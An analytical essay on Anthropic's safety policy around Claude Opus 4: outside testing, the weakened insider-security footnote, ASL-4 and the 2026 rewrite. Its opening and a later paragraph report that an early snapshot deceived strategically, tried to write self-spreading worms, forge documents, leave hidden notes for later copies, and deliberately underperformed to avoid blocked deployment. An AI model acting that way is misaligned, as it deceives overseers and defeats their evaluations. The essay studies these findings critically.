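Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4, a version saved partway through training. Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought none of this would have worked in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

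Anthropic called the increase in deception over Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning and said its own staff had seen much the same. It mostly blamed the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, and later restored it and made other changes. It also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost." But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and relied on its own automated audit to conclude that the final version behaved roughly like other deployed models.

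Mowshowitz praised Apollo for its warning and said that Anthropic "owed Apollo another crack" at a version Anthropic believed it had fixed. He quoted a harsher critic, who compared Anthropic to someone with dangerously high blood pressure who never goes back for another check-up. Mowshowitz answered that other companies were worse, but he agreed that Anthropic should have had the model retested. A second look would have been useful even if Anthropic had fixed the main fault, because a fault that obvious can hide subtler ones.

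This is a criticism of Anthropic's care more than its compliance. Version 2.2 of the policy sets thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for deception, and it doesn't let an outside tester veto a release. But one of Apollo's findings is indirectly relevant to compliance. Apollo found that the snapshot could deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would stop its deployment, and a model that does this on dangerous-capability tests could look safer than it is. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from those tests and found no such reasoning, though it accepted that leftover habits of refusal might still lower some scores.

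Replying online to criticism from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, a co-author of Anthropic's alignment assessment explained why a poor result on deception did not block the release. The assessment was never meant as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The co-author thought Opus 4 was not aligned well enough for a safety case to rest mostly on its alignment. The case would have to rest mainly on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, with ASL-3 covering misuse by people with basic training. The co-author first wrote that this was why Anthropic believed the model was safe to release, but later revised the statement to a personal view of what a safety case would say.

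Apollo's findings fit this argument, since Apollo judged that even the deceptive snapshot was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. But the argument gets weaker as models improve. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman (2025) described the company's later attempt at a full safety case on sabotage by Opus 4. He said the analysis took six months, identified nine representative routes to catastrophe, and found that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

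### The government institutes

The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4 before its release. Unlike Apollo, they examined dangers close to the policy's thresholds: weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. Anthropic also promised them a minimally redacted copy of its capability report, so they could compare the report's reasoning with their own results.

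Mowshowitz thinks the institutes are especially useful on nuclear weapons and other risks where the key information is classified. Anthropic does not test for nuclear or radiological risks itself. It relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives it only high-level results. Government testers may therefore know more about these dangers than Anthropic, which has to decide whether to release the model.

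The two institutes tested the model, but the system card does not give their findings, so the public does not know whether they agreed that it was far from ASL-4 or thought the new safeguards sufficient. The testing was also voluntary, and Mowshowitz argued that it "shouldn't be optional" for models this capable.

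## Did weakening the security rule eight days before release break the policy?

The amendment itself did not break the policy. Anthropic can change its own rules, and it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the rule then in force. It is less clear whether Anthropic had been meeting the stricter rule that applied until 14 May, because that depends on dates and security details it has not published.

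### What the footnote covered

Both versions of the policy list internal employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop, and both narrow that commitment in a footnote. In version 2.1, Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk," excluding only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In version 2.2, it commits to mitigating only "basic insider risk."

The new footnote classifies insiders by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Everyone else is a basic insider. Even a mediocre programmer therefore counts as sophisticated if they can request access.

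| Insider | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Has such access or can request it | In scope | Out of scope |
| Compromised by a state, but not highly sophisticated | In scope | Out of scope |
| Compromised by a state and highly sophisticated | Out of scope | Out of scope |

In its version history, Anthropic calls this a "minor revision." Whether it was minor depends largely on how many people have access, and Anthropic gave no number. It also didn't explain what counts as a system that processes weights. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised the change the day after the release, guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff. Mowshowitz leaned towards Greenblatt's view and thought the new wording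 could plausibly exclude far more employees than a company can safely assume are trustworthy.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it said the danger comes from many people getting an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights don't change that risk much. For AI R&D-4, it expects the danger to come mainly from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

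The argument about CBRN-3 is weaker than it looks, because if one employee stole the weights and put them online, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic could not patch this as it can patch a jailbreak. In its report on activating ASL-3, published the same month, Anthropic wrote that theft could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its threat model. Its argument therefore depends on theft by these insiders being unlikely, and the only reason it gives is that there are relatively few of them.

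Greenblatt added that someone might steal a model for an unrelated reason, such as its commercial value, and the weights could then spread widely. He also pointed out that criminal gangs, which the rule still covers, commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. He doubted that Anthropic could protect the weights from a gang using a staff member's access if it couldn't protect them from its own technical staff. Anthropic does still plan for that kind of attack, since its report lists compromised employee devices first among six routes of attack.

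Even so, Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security matters little at CBRN-3. He objected mainly to the argument about AI R&D-4. A model that can do a junior researcher's job could greatly speed up AI development for whoever stole it, including companies or governments that take fewer precautions. ASL-3 security also has to be enough until a model reaches the next threshold, which for AI research is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic might not require stronger security until AI was making AI research about five times faster. He thought AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security instead.

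This objection is persuasive, but it applies more to later models than to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic put under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Mowshowitz doesn't separate the two cases when he calls the change unjustified, and it was easier to defend for Opus 4 than he suggests.

### The security Anthropic put in place

Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives the company time to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte of weights, for example, would take about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second and more than eleven days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time," so they probably did not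 yet offer full protection in May 2025.

Anthropic also automatically enforces a rule that no one can access the weights on their own. An employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also blocks unapproved software on company devices and requires extra review of some changes to sensitive code.

The two-person rule applies to people who can request access to weights, whom the new footnote excludes. Anthropic was therefore still defending against them to some extent, but no longer promising that its defences were good enough. This makes the amendment less alarming in practice but harder to assess, because nobody outside the company knows whether those defences fell short of the old promise, or by how much.

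In its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security. It reported 5.2%, barely within that range, and that figure included people in "security-adjacent" roles. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Mowshowitz thought the measures were obvious and uncontroversial, though he wanted Anthropic to go somewhat further.

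### Was Anthropic already out of compliance?

Mowshowitz called it "dangerously bad form" to weaken the rule so close to the release. Even if the change was harmless, he wrote, it looked as though Anthropic would not meet the old standard in time, or had decided that doing so would cost too much. He thought the policy had to work as a precommitment, a promise that holds even when keeping it is inconvenient. He gave Anthropic credit for having a written policy and publishing its changes.

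Mowshowitz's more serious suggestion was that Anthropic might already have been breaking the old rule, since weights need protection before a model goes on sale. Both versions of the policy support that premise. They require Anthropic to meet the same conditions to "store" a model as to deploy one, so they also cover unreleased models.

Anthropic must apply ASL-3 security once it finds that it cannot rule out the need for it, but it has not said when it reached that conclusion about Claude Opus 4. If it did so before 14 May, the old footnote applied, and Anthropic needed security that met it or an acceptable substitute. If it did so between 14 and 22 May, only the new footnote applied. That would have kept Anthropic within the rules, but Greenblatt hoped it wasn't what happened, because Anthropic would then have decided at most eight days before the release. He thought it would be especially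 bad if Anthropic had delayed the tests until the rule was relaxed.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, since otherwise it had little reason to change the standard. He also described ways in which it could have complied throughout:

- It may have met the old standard for a while with measures that were too expensive to keep up.
- It may have deleted any copies of the weights outside its most secure storage until the new rule took effect.
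- A late security review may have found a weakness, which Anthropic covered with temporary measures until it changed the rule.

The policy allows temporary measures of this kind. If Anthropic can't meet ASL-3 at once, it must "act promptly" to reduce the risk, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. The policy's example is keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic must delete the weights. It must also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security is in place.

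These provisions make it hard for outsiders to establish a breach. The policy requires Anthropic to act promptly but sets no deadline, so a short gap in security would not necessarily violate it. Anthropic has to tell its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about interim measures, but not the public, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it took none. The old footnote also committed Anthropic to mitigating only "most" insider risk, so the company could have believed that it complied even if some staff were able to steal the weights.

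The public record shows that Anthropic relaxed the rule just before it first had to rely on the rule. Anthropic explained why it considered the looser rule sufficient, but not why it made the change that week. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove a breach. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to publish when it found it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, how many people had access, and an assessment of whether its security met version 2.1.

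Anthropic has admitted to breaking its policy before, in its October 2024 review. Besides late evaluations and weak testing methods, it reported replacing some tests named in the policy without amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. In one domain, it also had not designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy called for. It responded to most of these lapses partly by making the policy more flexible.

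That precedent makes Greenblatt's suspicion more plausible, because Anthropic had already loosened rules it had failed to meet. But in 2024 it disclosed the failures along with the changes. Anthropic reports no security lapse in May 2025 in its public log of policy updates, which now runs to August 2026.

### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning a different commitment, which Mowshowitz's post does not discuss. Lovely reported in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the 2023 policy promised to define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. Lovely pointed out that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4.

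A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that Anthropic had originally promised to define both the thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations," the tests that would show a model approaching them, before training an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic is right about the thresholds. In version 2.2, it defines CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 and describes the protections it expects each to require. It had also openly dropped its old commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. In the change log for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it explained that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels," and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

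Lovely is right that this was less than Anthropic had promised. Version 2.2 says ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states, but it leaves the details of ASL-4 to a future update. Anthropic also dropped the commitment less than two months before it would have come due. Lovely's complaint that the change was hard to find is weaker, because he updated his article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the version history, discussed the change.

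Releasing Claude Opus 4 without defining ASL-4 therefore did not breach version 2.2. But without that definition, Anthropic had said little about how it would protect a model that crossed the next threshold, which the original promise was meant to settle in advance.

### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was violating version 2.2 in another way. In that policy, Anthropic promises to protect against corporate espionage teams. But it runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build AI. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights. Habryka believed a competent team could then extract them.

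He thought this was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. He objected because Anthropic had promised to withstand such teams, and the policy made no exception for those with the best access.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models. He later said that the May amendment addressed Habryka's concern. That is a different defence, because it suggests that Anthropic doesn't have to be protected against the attack, whereas he had first said that it was.

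Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also said at first that the amendment put this threat out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access. Habryka answered that this could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. He then explained that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. He asked around but was still not sure why the footnote referred to systems that process weights.

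Karnofsky read the rule as still requiring protection against data-centre workers who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said the judgement was not his to make. Another commenter argued that Amazon builds its servers so that no employee can reach customers' data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to the hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

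The comments don't settle whether Anthropic breached the policy, because that depends on technical facts about the data centres that outsiders can't check. They do help show how much the May amendment changed. If Anthropic meant to exclude only people with authorised access to the weights, the change was smaller than Greenblatt feared, and "minor" is a fairer description. But the footnote doesn't limit the exclusion that way, and six months later a senior employee who was defending it could not explain its wording.

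### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls it the most significant update yet. Karnofsky defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

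Mowshowitz replied in April with two posts. In the first, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He agreed that it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a policy it would not follow, and especially better than "silently changing the RSP right before a release." He also listed as one of the old policy's failings that Anthropic had changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient."

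The disagreement is largely about what the old policy promised. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, had once told a critic who said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause that the conditions were very clear, and that the security requirements alone could force a pause. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that it stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz found this reading of the original comment convincing. But he thought Anthropic had benefited from the stronger impression its staff gave, and that it was misleading to call such rules commitments.

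Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. By Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky now thinks that being unable to prevent theft of its weights is not a reason for Anthropic to slow down, even for a model past AI R&D-5. In his second post, Mowshowitz welcomed the new policy's call for protection against insiders. He said Anthropic recommends this protection for the whole industry, covering even chief executives. But he saw "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, and no check that a model must pass before release.

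Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. Others loosened requirements. For example, Anthropic had promised to show its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees.

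The rewrite changed Mowshowitz's view of the policy as a precommitment. In May 2025, he had complained that a late amendment made it a weaker precommitment than it needed to be. By April 2026, he had concluded that it "did not strongly commit Anthropic to anything," and that what remained were statements of intent. In the same post, he wrote that goals are "weak precommitment devices" once a company no longer wants to meet them. He still thought the old commitments had done some good, because breaking them made people angry and so had a downside for Anthropic. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost to itself.
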